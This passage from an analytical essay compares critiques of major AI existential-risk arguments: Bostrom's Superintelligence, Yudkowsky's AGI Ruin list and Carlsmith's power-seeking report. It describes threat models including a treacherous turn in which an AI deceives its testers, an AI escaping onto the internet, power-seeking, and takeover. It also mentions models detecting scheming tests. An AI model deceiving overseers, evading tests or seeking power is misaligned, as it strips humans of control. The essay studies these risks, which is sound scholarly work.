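| Between 10 and 25 years from now | 7.5% |
| Over 25 years from now | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni regarded anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. On that basis 92.5% of the respondents saw no foreseeable threat.

One of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years" was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who was worried about this threat. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointing out that Bostrom explicitly denies that his argument depends on an imminent breakthrough. Bostrom even thinks the typical dates in his own surveys allow too little chance of a late arrival. Dafoe and Russell attribute the book's impact to its clear explanation of why superintelligent AI could have arbitrarily bad consequences and why people should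 start work on the problem well in advance, neither of which Etzioni's survey addressed.

They added that Etzioni hadn't asked about danger, whereas Bostrom had. In a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad on balance or extremely bad for humanity. This comparison is a little generous to Bostrom, because "bad on balance" could mean mass unemployment. We can't tell from the figure how many of the researchers saw at least a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe.

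Dafoe and Russell also rejected Etzioni's complaint that gloomy predictions ignore the benefits of AI. They compared it to telling nuclear engineers not to study meltdowns because electricity might become cheap. In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented what Bostrom's work implied, but still thought claims about AI risk should rest on data.

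Dafoe and Russell fairly clearly have the better argument about Bostrom's book. Etzioni's numbers matter for how urgently anyone should have acted in 2016, since a problem 60 years away leaves more time than one 15 years away, but he could have made that point without mentioning Bostrom.

### Garfinkel and the arguments that may not be there

In an interview released by the careers organization 80,000 Hours in 2020, Garfinkel explained at length why he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* and related writing very compelling. Unlike Etzioni, he still regarded AI safety as a high priority.

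Garfinkel gave his main reason afterwards, in written answers to readers. When developers train a system, its goals and abilities take shape together, whereas the classic story involves a very capable system that turns out to have a bad goal. He imagines a house-cleaning robot whose only goal is to minimize dust. Even developers who thought this was a good idea would discover their mistake during training, probably before the robot could work a doorknob and certainly before it could take over the world. More generally, almost any goal that people write by hand will soon look inappropriate, so sensible developers will have to find ways for systems to learn what people want.

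Garfinkel concluded that AI would cause a catastrophe by accident only if training methods that looked promising still produced systems that would kill everyone, and people failed to notice until they had built such systems. He was skeptical of both conditions, and more so because he expected gradual progress. This objection applies to other texts too.

Søren Elverlin replied with about 80 minutes of video, made for a reading group on AI safety. He said that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticized appear neither in *Superintelligence* nor in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. He also thought an interview was a poor way to criticize a text, because people speak less precisely than they write and rarely say which passage they mean. The interviewer, Howie Lempel, pointed out that Garfinkel had put versions of some of the arguments in writing. Elverlin had seen these documents but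 dismissed them early on, which he acknowledged might have been a mistake.

Elverlin's complaint is a good reason to check each point in the interview against the book before citing it as a refutation. It does less damage to Garfinkel's own position, because he had said he was also criticizing related writing, and at least one of his targets is in the book. The AI that tries to make its sponsor happy by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain is the same sort of story as the robot that minimizes dust.

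Bostrom's answer to the robot is the treacherous turn, in which developers miss the problem because their AI is clever enough to pass the tests. Garfinkel's developers notice it because the robot is too simple to hide it. A system that improves gradually will start out like the robot and later become able to deceive its developers, so the dispute is about whether they can fix its goals before it learns to conceal them. Garfinkel gives good reasons to think they will get many chances to do this, but he doesn't show that they will get enough.

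### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

Garfinkel doubted that the argument fits the way people actually build AI. Müller and Cannon objected to its logic in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They accepted both premises of the argument as they reconstructed it, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

Müller and Cannon take "intelligence" to mean *general intelligence* in the premise about superintelligence. They quote Bostrom's definition in *Superintelligence*, which requires an intellect to greatly exceed human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". In the orthogonality thesis, they take the word to mean *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. A general intelligence could reflect on its goals and drop the bad ones, as people sometimes do. A purely instrumental one might not, but then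 Müller and Cannon wonder how it would become dangerous. A chess program, for example, can beat any human at chess but knows nothing about the world beyond the board.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI suppose that it could realize that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and even that killing all humans would improve its chances, but never that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary, and ask why a program that can think beyond the game to its own power supply couldn't also question its goal.

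Häggström answers that a superintelligent AI can reflect on its goal and still keep it. A superintelligent Go player could consider the idea that killing everybody is wrong, but it would judge the idea only by how many games it wins, and by that standard killing everybody isn't bad in itself. Likewise, an AI devoted to making paperclips could ask whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. It would decide by working out which goal leads to more paperclips, and it would normally keep the one it had.

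Häggström describes an exception. A stronger AI captures the paperclip maker, offers it a permanent heap of paperclips the size of a mountain if it adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and threatens to destroy every paperclip if it refuses. The paperclip maker would switch goals, because switching produces more paperclips. Häggström therefore thinks that the instrumental notion of intelligence is enough for both premises, since reflection on goals is a skill that an agent can use to serve its goals. Similarly, a con artist may understand exactly how much the victims will suffer and use that knowledge to choose them.

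Häggström admits that his reply could fail if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them would compel it to act on them. He is skeptical of this combination but doesn't rule it out. He also concedes that his defense is slightly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal.

I think Häggström's reply refutes the charge that the argument is invalid, but leaves a disagreement about the nature of morality that a closer reading of Bostrom won't settle. A closer reading would have helped Müller and Cannon on two other points. Their reconstruction has no premise about instrumental convergence, although they discuss the idea later. Betz's map lists it alongside the orthogonality thesis as direct support for the conclusion. Müller and Cannon also state that people who warn of existential risk do not hold that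 human extinction might be ethically best and yet sad for us. Häggström points to a passage in *Superintelligence* that comes very close to that view, where Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires turning all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure, and suggests a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way.

### How philosophers use it now

Recent philosophical work tends to address one part of the book at a time. David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. Thorstad treats Bostrom's book and Chalmers's 2010 paper as the leading philosophical defenses of this claim, and argues that both rely on growth assumptions they don't adequately support. His reasons include that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, and that a single bottleneck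 can slow a whole process of improvement. In terms of Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance may rise along with optimization power.

Thorstad's 2026 paper on power-seeking deals separately with instrumental convergence. Separating it from the argument about growth makes sense, because someone could accept everything Thorstad says about growth and still worry about systems that reach dangerous levels of ability over 30 years. The survey by Bales and colleagues also distinguishes the two. Philosophers still use Bostrom as a standard source, but they don't need to accept or reject his 2014 argument as a whole.

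### What has dated

Bostrom wrote the book before companies trained large language models on human writing. The excerpt on the treacherous turn has an AI pursue its final goal "as specified", which suggests that somebody wrote the goal down. Developers now start with a model that has learned a lot about what people value, then train it further with examples and feedback. Garfinkel correctly predicted that people would have to move beyond hand-written goals.

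A language model can recognize that a sponsor who asks to be happy doesn't want electrodes implanted in their brain, but critics sometimes infer too much from this. Bostrom's AI can recognize it too. He says that the sponsor might not have wanted the electrodes and that the AI will implant them anyway if that best fulfills its goal. The danger he describes comes from the system's goal, so a better understanding of human wishes doesn't remove it.

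The step from "almost any goal is possible" to "the goal will probably be alien to us" has lost force. It was a more natural assumption about a mind that programmers would write from scratch. For a model trained on human text, a proponent has to say what goals that training is likely to produce and whether the model has a stable final goal. The book's arguments can't settle either question. Such a model may also behave well simply because its training rewarded cooperation, with no plan to act differently later.

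Other parts of the book still apply. In Bostrom's story, nobody stops in time because the industry is large, prestigious scientists have built careers on it, and people have invested too much to pull back. Bostrom also warns that a system may pass safety tests because it has a reason to pass them, whether or not it is safe. OpenAI's tests for scheming ran into a version of this problem, because the models sometimes detected that they were being tested.

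### What Bostrom has argued since

In the book, Bostrom compares humanity facing an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb". In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure aging and disease, so refusing to build one is also dangerous, at least for people alive now.

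His simplest model compares two life expectancies. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that everyone could have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years (1 divided by 0.0007). If launching superintelligence immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

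(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the same calculation would put the limit at about 33%.

Later models include the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. They also account for people who care less about the distant future, or who value an extra decade less if they already expect to live for centuries. The best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to matter, because they can then study it directly. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He warns that badly implemented pauses could do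 more harm than good.

The paper deliberately leaves out future generations, so it counts only the remaining years that people alive today would lose in an extinction. That omits much of what makes existential risks seem special. A 2003 paper by Bostrom showed that very long delays can be worthwhile in theory once future people count. In a comment on the forum version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom says he wouldn't endorse this limited perspective all things considered, but that it could be one component of a more plausible view.

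Häggström defended the argument of *Superintelligence*. Five years later, in *Full speed ahead*, he reads Bostrom's paper as a case for speeding up AI development, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

The paper is consistent with the book. In the book, Bostrom gives reasons to think that the risk is substantial. In the paper, he still writes that launching superintelligence "entails substantial risk", but he asks how much risk would be worth taking. Many readers took the book as an argument for great caution, though, and Bostrom now thinks that too much caution could also be fatal for existing people.

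### How much authority does it have left?

The book is still a fair source for Bostrom's view that superintelligence could be catastrophic, but not for his current view of what to do about it. Critics of his policy advice should quote the 2026 paper.

Other proponents endorse *Superintelligence* only in part. Dafoe and Russell defended its core in 2016, but when a reader asked Garfinkel in 2020 for the best introduction to AI risk, he recommended Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). He liked that it was more up to date and less tied to one scenario. In the same discussion, Wei Dai, who was pessimistic about AI, said that the classic arguments had never fully captured his reasons and that he and others had been pointing out problems with them for years.

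*Superintelligence* has undoubtedly influenced philosophers and journalists, at least. That is probably why critics kept choosing to criticize it, and why several could attack a version of it that its defenders didn't recognize.

*Superintelligence* is still one of the best places to find the general structure of the risk case, especially the treacherous turn, which any critic who trusts testing has to answer. It is much weaker on why AI systems trained on human writing would end up with goals that are bad for us. Many people worried about AI have already stopped relying on the 2014 book's claims about hand-written goals and an overnight takeoff, so a critic who refutes only those claims hasn't answered their case.

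## Can Yudkowsky's list of lethalities speak for other proponents?

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022, is a much more pessimistic version of the risk case than Bostrom's. Some of its 43 numbered items are reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, and others are reasons a particular plan for surviving it would fail.

Yudkowsky wrote a list because he had failed several times to write something better organized. People came to him with different ideas about how we might survive, and some got upset if he didn't start with the point they considered most important. He called the result "a poorly organized list of individual rants" and said the alternative was to publish nothing.

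Most items on Yudkowsky's list are replies to particular hopes for avoiding disaster, not premises of a single argument. A critic who refutes the item about playing AIs off against each other has defended that plan but hasn't answered the other items. But Yudkowsky never explains how the items combine, so a reader who accepts half of them can't tell how worried to be.

The list has three sections:

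- Section A (items 1 to 9) is about why we can't avoid the problem. It includes Yudkowsky's usual example of how an AI could win, in which it tricks someone into mixing proteins that build tiny machines, and these later kill everybody at once.
- Section B (items 10 to 36) covers the technical difficulties. Training in safe conditions may not carry over to dangerous ones, it may not produce the intended goals, and nobody can read an AI's thoughts well enough to check.
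- Section C (items 37 to 43) is about people. Yudkowsky says that the field of AI safety isn't making real progress, that nobody has a plan, and that nobody else wrote the list before he did.

Yudkowsky begins with three warnings. First, readers must already know what orthogonality and instrumental convergence are and why they're true, and anyone who doesn't needs a different introduction. Second, he sets a very modest standard for "alignment". He would accept an AGI that did some enormously useful job with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people, so critics who accuse him of demanding perfection have misread him. Third, he doesn't think the problem is impossible. He says we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

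### Three of the lethalities

Item 3 is that we must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Researchers can learn from the failures of weak systems, because those failures don't kill us. At some point, though, somebody will run a system that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong, and if its developers have made a serious mistake, they won't get to correct it. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a system clever enough to get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter on the computers it hacks. Yudkowsky thinks nearly all of the danger comes from having only one try, and that with unlimited retries people would find out what works within a hundred years.

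In item 10, Yudkowsky argues that the conditions in which developers train an AI won't be similar enough to those in which it could be dangerous. Developers can't let a dangerous AI kill people and then penalize it for doing so. They have to train it where it can do no harm, and hope that it behaves just as well the first time it has new options and everyone's lives are at stake.

Yudkowsky argues in item 5 that building only weak AI wouldn't protect us, because somebody else will later build a stronger one. He expects that within two years of one developer being able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well (item 4), so one developer's caution wouldn't save anybody. He concludes in item 6 that the first developer must use its AGI for a pivotal act that stops the rest. His example is burning all GPUs, the chips that run AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only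 to indicate roughly how much power the act would take. An AI that powerful could also kill us, so developers can't avoid the first critical try by keeping their AI weak.

In item 16, Yudkowsky argues that training an AI on an exact objective doesn't produce an AI that pursues that objective in new circumstances. His evidence is the comparison with natural selection that Erhardt later used. Evolution selected our ancestors only for passing on their genes, yet we invented contraception. In item 21, he adds a reason to expect the same from AI. Training corrects a system's false beliefs because they make its predictions fail, but it doesn't correct a goal that causes no problems during training, even if that goal would be terrible elsewhere. He concludes that abilities will carry over to new situations better than good goals will.

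### Bensinger's ten basics

Bensinger often cited the list to explain why he was worried, but he found it relatively long and thought it emphasized open technical problems over "the basics". In April 2023, shortly before his exchange with Chalmers, he posted ten points that he would use instead:

1. General intelligence is very powerful, and AI with human-level ability in the sciences will probably far outperform us almost immediately.
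2. The danger lies in any plan that pushes the world into a sufficiently hard-to-reach state, and doesn't depend on self-awareness.
3. Current methods are on track to produce something more like a random successful plan than like the plan of a very clever human civilization.
4. What makes humans different is a lot of complicated machinery in our brains, so raising an AI like a child won't make it safe.
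5. Such AI could well be 5 or 15 years away.
6. We don't know how to align it, and have made little progress in ten years.
7. Complex new software nearly always goes wrong in ways its makers didn't expect.
8. Neither AI researchers nor the wider world are taking the problem seriously.
9. Developers can adjust how an AI behaves, but can't directly design what goes on inside it.
10. We lack abilities that a safe civilization would have, such as checking that an AI is thinking only about the task in front of it.

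In points 2 to 4, Bensinger argues for what Yudkowsky had told his readers to accept in advance. Suppose we picked a random plan from all those that would succeed in copying a human brain into software. Bensinger thought carrying it out would very probably kill us, because most such plans involve gathering resources and removing threats. He considered the situation extremely dire but not hopeless, and thought people could solve each difficulty taken separately.

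Bensinger worked with Yudkowsky and largely shared his conclusion, but even he wanted a different text for the basics, so the list can't be a complete statement of MIRI's case, let alone anyone else's. MIRI later filled part of this gap by putting an edited version on its website, which opens by explaining orthogonality and instrumental convergence. The complaint that Yudkowsky never says why an AI would want to harm us therefore applies to the 2022 post but not to the edited version. The edited version has 36 numbered items, cuts Section C to a few paragraphs, and omits the passages in which Yudkowsky doubts that anyone else could have written the list. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their 2025 book for readers new to the subject.

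### Christiano's agreements and disagreements

Two weeks after the list appeared, Paul Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which contains 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He mostly stated the disagreements without arguing for them.

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky on a large part of the risk case. He thought that powerful AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He expected that once AI was having a large impact, the world would become unrecognizable within years, possibly months. COVID had lowered his confidence that people would rise to such a challenge. Anyone who quotes his disagreements to show that experts reject the risk case is misusing them.

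Christiano accepted that we have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thought Yudkowsky often treated this as if it meant we can't learn anything about alignment from earlier failures. Christiano expected to learn a lot from them. He was more worried that nothing would force developers to use what they had learned, since they can build valuable products without solving alignment.

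Christiano considered the idea of a pivotal act misguided. An aligned AI could reduce the danger gradually, for example by speeding up alignment research or convincingly demonstrating the risk. He also pointed out that a company powerful enough to shut down everyone else's computers could dictate a new world order, and that governments would see it as a threat to their existence.

He thought animal breeding was a better comparison than evolution, because developers can shape training deliberately. He expected that breeding humans to be friendly and accept correction would work across the present range of human behavior, though it might break down far beyond that. His analogy seems better than Yudkowsky's, but it leaves some of the worry in place, since a superintelligence would be far beyond that range.

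Christiano thought Yudkowsky raised many good points but made assertions much stronger than his arguments supported. He saw the list as mainly rhetoric or teaching. A report from the Alignment Research Center, which he ran, had already described at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity, about half of which overlapped with Yudkowsky's.

The comments on Christiano's post show why silence about Yudkowsky's list is poor evidence of endorsement. One researcher had privately written a list of disagreements when Yudkowsky's post appeared, and found that it largely matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" and wondered whether people had been afraid to disagree until Christiano did. Another commenter had expected Yudkowsky's list to contain new and deeper obstacles, and was relieved to find none.

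Christiano has since moved closer to Yudkowsky on takeoff speed. In 2026 a forum commenter reported that Christiano now gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, by which he means that the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. We can't infer from this whether he has also changed his mind on pivotal acts.

### What DeepMind's alignment team thought

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (August 2022) provides the most detailed evidence of endorsement. Eight people, from alignment teams that had perhaps 20 to 25 members, rated all 43 items from "agree" to "disagree" and added anonymous comments. They had all read the original at some point, but some rated the items from summaries of a sentence or two. They stressed that they weren't speaking for DeepMind or its other safety researchers.

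The team picked out the items with the most agreement, the most disagreement and the most division, which leaves 14 that fell into none of these groups:

| Result | Number of items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 9 | Human ability is no ceiling (1); a misaligned superintelligence could easily take over (2); training doesn't reliably instill its own objective (16) |
| Most disagreement | 4 | Someone must perform a pivotal act (6); surviving worlds would have a plan by now (42) |
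| Most divided | 16 | The world can't cooperate to avoid AGI (4); abilities carry over further than alignment (21); AI thinks in utterly alien ways (33) |
| None of these | 14 | The first critical try (3); nobody knows what is going on inside AI systems (25) |

The team counted nine agreements and four disagreements, but the nine probably overstate how much of the risk case these people shared with Yudkowsky. People often agreed with a statement but disagreed about how much danger followed from it. One person, for example, accepted item 1 but not the implication that AI would pass the human level in a sudden jump. The team concluded that it should have collected two scores for each item, one for the statement and one for its implications.

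Item 3, which Yudkowsky considers the source of nearly all the danger, didn't make the top group. All four people whose comments on it appear in the post mostly agreed with it, though two called it misleading and referred readers to Christiano's objection. A third said that the item is true by definition if "dangerous" just means that failure leads to extinction.

The team's rejection of item 6 also affected its responses to some other items. The team thought something had to end the period of greatest risk, but not a single dramatic act by a few people. On each of items 7 and 9, a respondent agreed only if "pivotal act" meant an act of that kind, and one respondent rejected item 30 because of the same idea. A large part of the list is about how hard it would be to perform a pivotal act safely, and that part is much less persuasive to anyone who expects governments and companies to cooperate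 instead.

These are opinions from 2022, and later evidence is thinner. In a review about a year later, the person who ran the survey guessed that the results still held or had moved somewhat toward disagreement, but hadn't repeated it. No other group seemed to have tried one. In December 2025 Rohin Shah, the head of AGI safety and alignment at what is now Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he found catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to justify a lot of work, but knew of "no particularly compelling argument" that it would happen by default. Companies were then training AIs on tasks that lasted a week at most, so he expected the AIs to learn to grab short-term rewards, not to develop ambitious long-term goals.

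People outside the companies don't generally share Yudkowsky's near-certainty either. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in the field who were about to attend a summit on existential risk estimated the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The median was 25%, so at least half of them thought humanity would probably avoid both outcomes.

### Pope answers a podcast

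In March 2023 Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, criticized Yudkowsky's views without using the list. He responded instead to an interview on the podcast Bankless, in which Yudkowsky had argued that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Pope had seen people complain that optimists didn't engage with the pessimists' specific arguments. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* quotes claims from the podcast in order and answers each one.

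Yudkowsky said that the space of possible minds is very wide and that all humans occupy one tiny corner of it. Pope replied that developers can reach only a small part of that space, and that this part is unusually close to us because they train AI mostly on human text. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million adjustable numbers by varying only 40 of them. This is decent evidence that similar training leads to similar systems, but weaker evidence about goals, since two people with very similar brains can want very different things.

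Pope considered the comparison with evolution completely wrong. Evolution could shape our values only indirectly, through how we learn and what we find rewarding, and our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness to value. Training adjusts an AI's values and thinking directly, and the AI will presumably have a concept of human values while this happens. Yudkowsky's example in the podcast was ice cream, a later invention that suits our taste buds even better than the honey and fresh meat we evolved to like. Pope answered that people come to crave ice cream because eating it rewards them. He concluded that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions, though he didn't claim this would be easy.

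Pope also objected to Yudkowsky's example of a hard alignment task, which is getting an AI to copy a strawberry down to the cellular level without destroying the world. He said that nobody could raise a child to care only about copying strawberries, and that an AI would have no examples of people doing it to learn from. He thought it would be better to train an AI on broad aims, such as following instructions and not disrupting things, and then ask it to copy a strawberry.

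Some of Pope's readers commented that they wanted to hear more about evolution, so he added a longer explanation of how it differs from AI training.

Answering a podcast let Pope quote the simple words and vivid examples that Yudkowsky was using with the general public that year. A critic of the list has to choose among 43 items written partly for insiders, and may pick one that few people remember.

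But he also missed replies that Yudkowsky had already written. Yudkowsky answers the advice not to reward bad actions in item 10, where he argues that developers can't safely let an AI attempt the worst actions in order to penalize them. He adds in item 20 that human raters make predictable mistakes and will sometimes reward the wrong thing. The strawberry puzzle, which looks arbitrary in the podcast, makes more sense after item 6, because a pivotal act would also require an AI to do one very difficult thing and then leave the world alone.

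In item 15, Yudkowsky predicts that readers will say evolution differs from the way developers train AI. He calls this a rationalization and replies that evolution is the only process we have seen produce general intelligence. That isn't a very good answer, since a single case tells us little about AI training if the two differ in a way that matters, and Pope had named a difference that does seem to matter. Still, a critic answering the list would have had to explain why Yudkowsky's reply falls short.

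Pope's title and quotations show that he was answering a podcast, so he didn't mislead anyone. But it would be a mistake to cite his post as a refutation of *AGI Ruin* without checking which items the post addresses.

### Why Habryka links to it and Barnett avoided it

Habryka linked to the list because it covers so much, and others also use it as a catalogue. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) calls it a well-known summary of the field and uses it as the baseline for measuring researchers' progress since.

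Even as a catalogue, the list needs interpretation. In item 8, Yudkowsky says that an AI that is good at things we want will also be good at things we don't want, just as nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones. One participant in a 2026 forum discussion thought this had proved wrong, because companies spend billions training particular skills and the gains carry over only a little to others. Habryka replied that models trained to be good software engineers also become good lawyers. They disagreed partly about AI and partly about what Yudkowsky had meant.

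Barnett knew that many effective altruists accepted the basic arguments but disagreed with Yudkowsky. He passed over the list because he thought criticism of MIRI's views was already "relatively saturated", which suggests that another critique would add little, not that the list is weak.

The DeepMind ratings suggest that he was right to look elsewhere, at least if he meant to attack the most distinctive claims. Most of that team already rejected the argument for a pivotal act, so refuting it would have told them nothing new. Refuting item 16 would have challenged a claim that they and Yudkowsky both accepted.

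## Is Carlsmith's report the best target for a premise-by-premise critique?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, gave six premises, estimated how likely each one was, and multiplied the probabilities. He hoped that laying out what he called the "core argument" would make it easier to debate. A critic can say which premise is wrong and work out how much that lowers the estimated risk. This isn't possible with Bostrom's book or with Yudkowsky's list, which leaves readers to work out how its 43 items combine.

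Carlsmith's report is the best target for most critics who want to go through the case one premise at a time. It is a worse target for those who want to refute people nearly certain of disaster, because Carlsmith wasn't one of them and doesn't give their reasons.

### The six premises

The report is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. And they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

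This is a lower bar than superintelligence. An AI that was excellent at hacking but bad at poetry could qualify. Carlsmith also puts less weight than earlier writers on an intelligence explosion or a single dominant system, and he tries not to rely on utility functions. The standard objections to Bostrom's fast takeoff and to Erhardt's sixteen lines therefore barely weaken his argument.

Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true:

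| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
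| 5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%.

Premise 3 is the easiest to misread. Carlsmith thought it would be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power, but he gave the premise only a 40% probability because developers only need a system to behave well in the situations it will actually meet, and they can limit those situations. A dangerous system also has to look good enough to deploy, and he expected ordinary testing to expose many that weren't successfully hiding their goals.

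Premise 4 involves a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. That would be terrible, but it is far short of the end of human control in premise 5. Carlsmith expected people to respond to early failures with product recalls, regulations and perhaps bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. He thought these responses might not be enough if AI improved very quickly, or if safe methods cost so much that careful developers fell behind careless ones.

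Premise 6 depends on the definition of existential catastrophe. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so a takeover by AIs that went on to create a wonderful future might not count. If any permanent loss of human control counts, premise 6 is automatically true and the calculation stops at 5.4%. The choice of definition barely changes Carlsmith's total, but it matters a lot to readers who suspect that AIs might run things well.

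### What happens when the numbers change

Doubling the probability of any premise doubles the final estimate. Raising premise 3 from 40% to 80% gives about 10%, and cutting it to 10% gives 1.3%. A reader in 2026 who considers the first two premises settled could set both to 100%, keep Carlsmith's other figures, and also get about 10%.

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his own estimate had risen above 10%. He didn't say in the note which premises' probabilities he had changed. Critics who quote 5% as his view are using a number he gave up more than four years ago.

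Carlsmith never had much confidence in his overall estimate. When he tried low and high values for the premises, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. The estimate also leaves out other ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as by giving too much power to the wrong people.

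Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities, and twelve allowed it to publish them. Their totals run from 0.00002%, or one in five million, to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. Some of them reached their totals in very different ways:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
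| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Joe Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Wallace and the engineer both arrived at 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would be able to build such systems by 2070 but expected serious trouble if the first three premises were true. The engineer was fairly sure that the systems would be possible but thought people would probably prevent the serious trouble. If they had reported only their totals, they would have seemed to agree.

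Thorstad's estimate is tiny almost entirely because of premises 3 and 5. If each of those were 40%, as in Carlsmith's report, and Thorstad's other numbers stayed the same, the total would be about 0.7%, which is 32,000 times higher. Arguing about when powerful AI will arrive would therefore probably do little to change Thorstad's mind.

In 2023, 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, went through the same exercise. Their median total was 1%. They gave only 40% to premise 6, which suggests many thought humanity could permanently lose control without that being an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith said he hadn't moved his own estimate far toward theirs.

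Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he had also put in his own numbers, before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then decided that he had underestimated premise 4 and that 4% was more accurate. His result could mean that Carlsmith's total was sensible, or that anyone who multiplies six uncertain numbers will get a small result.

### Does multiplying the steps understate the risk?

Nate Soares suspected the second explanation. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he called the report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned" but thought its method gives answers that are much too low. People who want to seem reasonable tend to give each step a probability near 50%. Six such steps multiply to about 1.6%, and three to 12.5%. Soares worried that Carlsmith's 5%, which is between the two, mostly reflected the number of steps in the argument. This mistake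 is known as the *multi-stage fallacy*.

Part of the problem is that the steps can share a cause. Suppose, for illustration, that three steps all depend on whether governments and companies are competent, and that there is a 50% chance that they are. If they are incompetent, each step has an 80% chance of going wrong, and if they are competent, each has a 20% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance of going wrong overall, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. But the true chance of all three going wrong is 26%, because each failure makes it more likely that governments and companies are incompetent. A careful forecaster would give the first step a 50% chance of going wrong, the second 68% if the first had gone wrong, and the third 76% if both had.

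Carlsmith does ask for this, since each probability is conditional on the previous premises being true. But it is hard to really imagine that they are. He told Soares that he was considering a higher figure for premise 5, because AIs that did a trillion dollars of damage might be more likely to take over completely than he had assumed. Raising it from 40% to 60% would bring his total to 7.7%.

Soares also tested the effect on himself. He got 77% (0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95) with a three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, and 69% with all six premises. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, and he raised the same worry about multi-stage arguments. So the effect seems real, but it is much too small to explain the difference between 5% and 77%.

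Most of that difference comes from disagreement about the world. In the three-premise version, Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that alignment is much harder than building dangerous but attractive systems, while Soares gave 95%. Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that the resulting systems would then cause an existential catastrophe, and Soares gave 95%. Carlsmith's short version also comes to about 5%, but this isn't an independent check, because he had tried to keep the two versions consistent.

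Still, a modest bias in the same direction on every premise would matter. If each of Carlsmith's six probabilities moved halfway to 100%, his overall estimate would rise from 5% to 29%.

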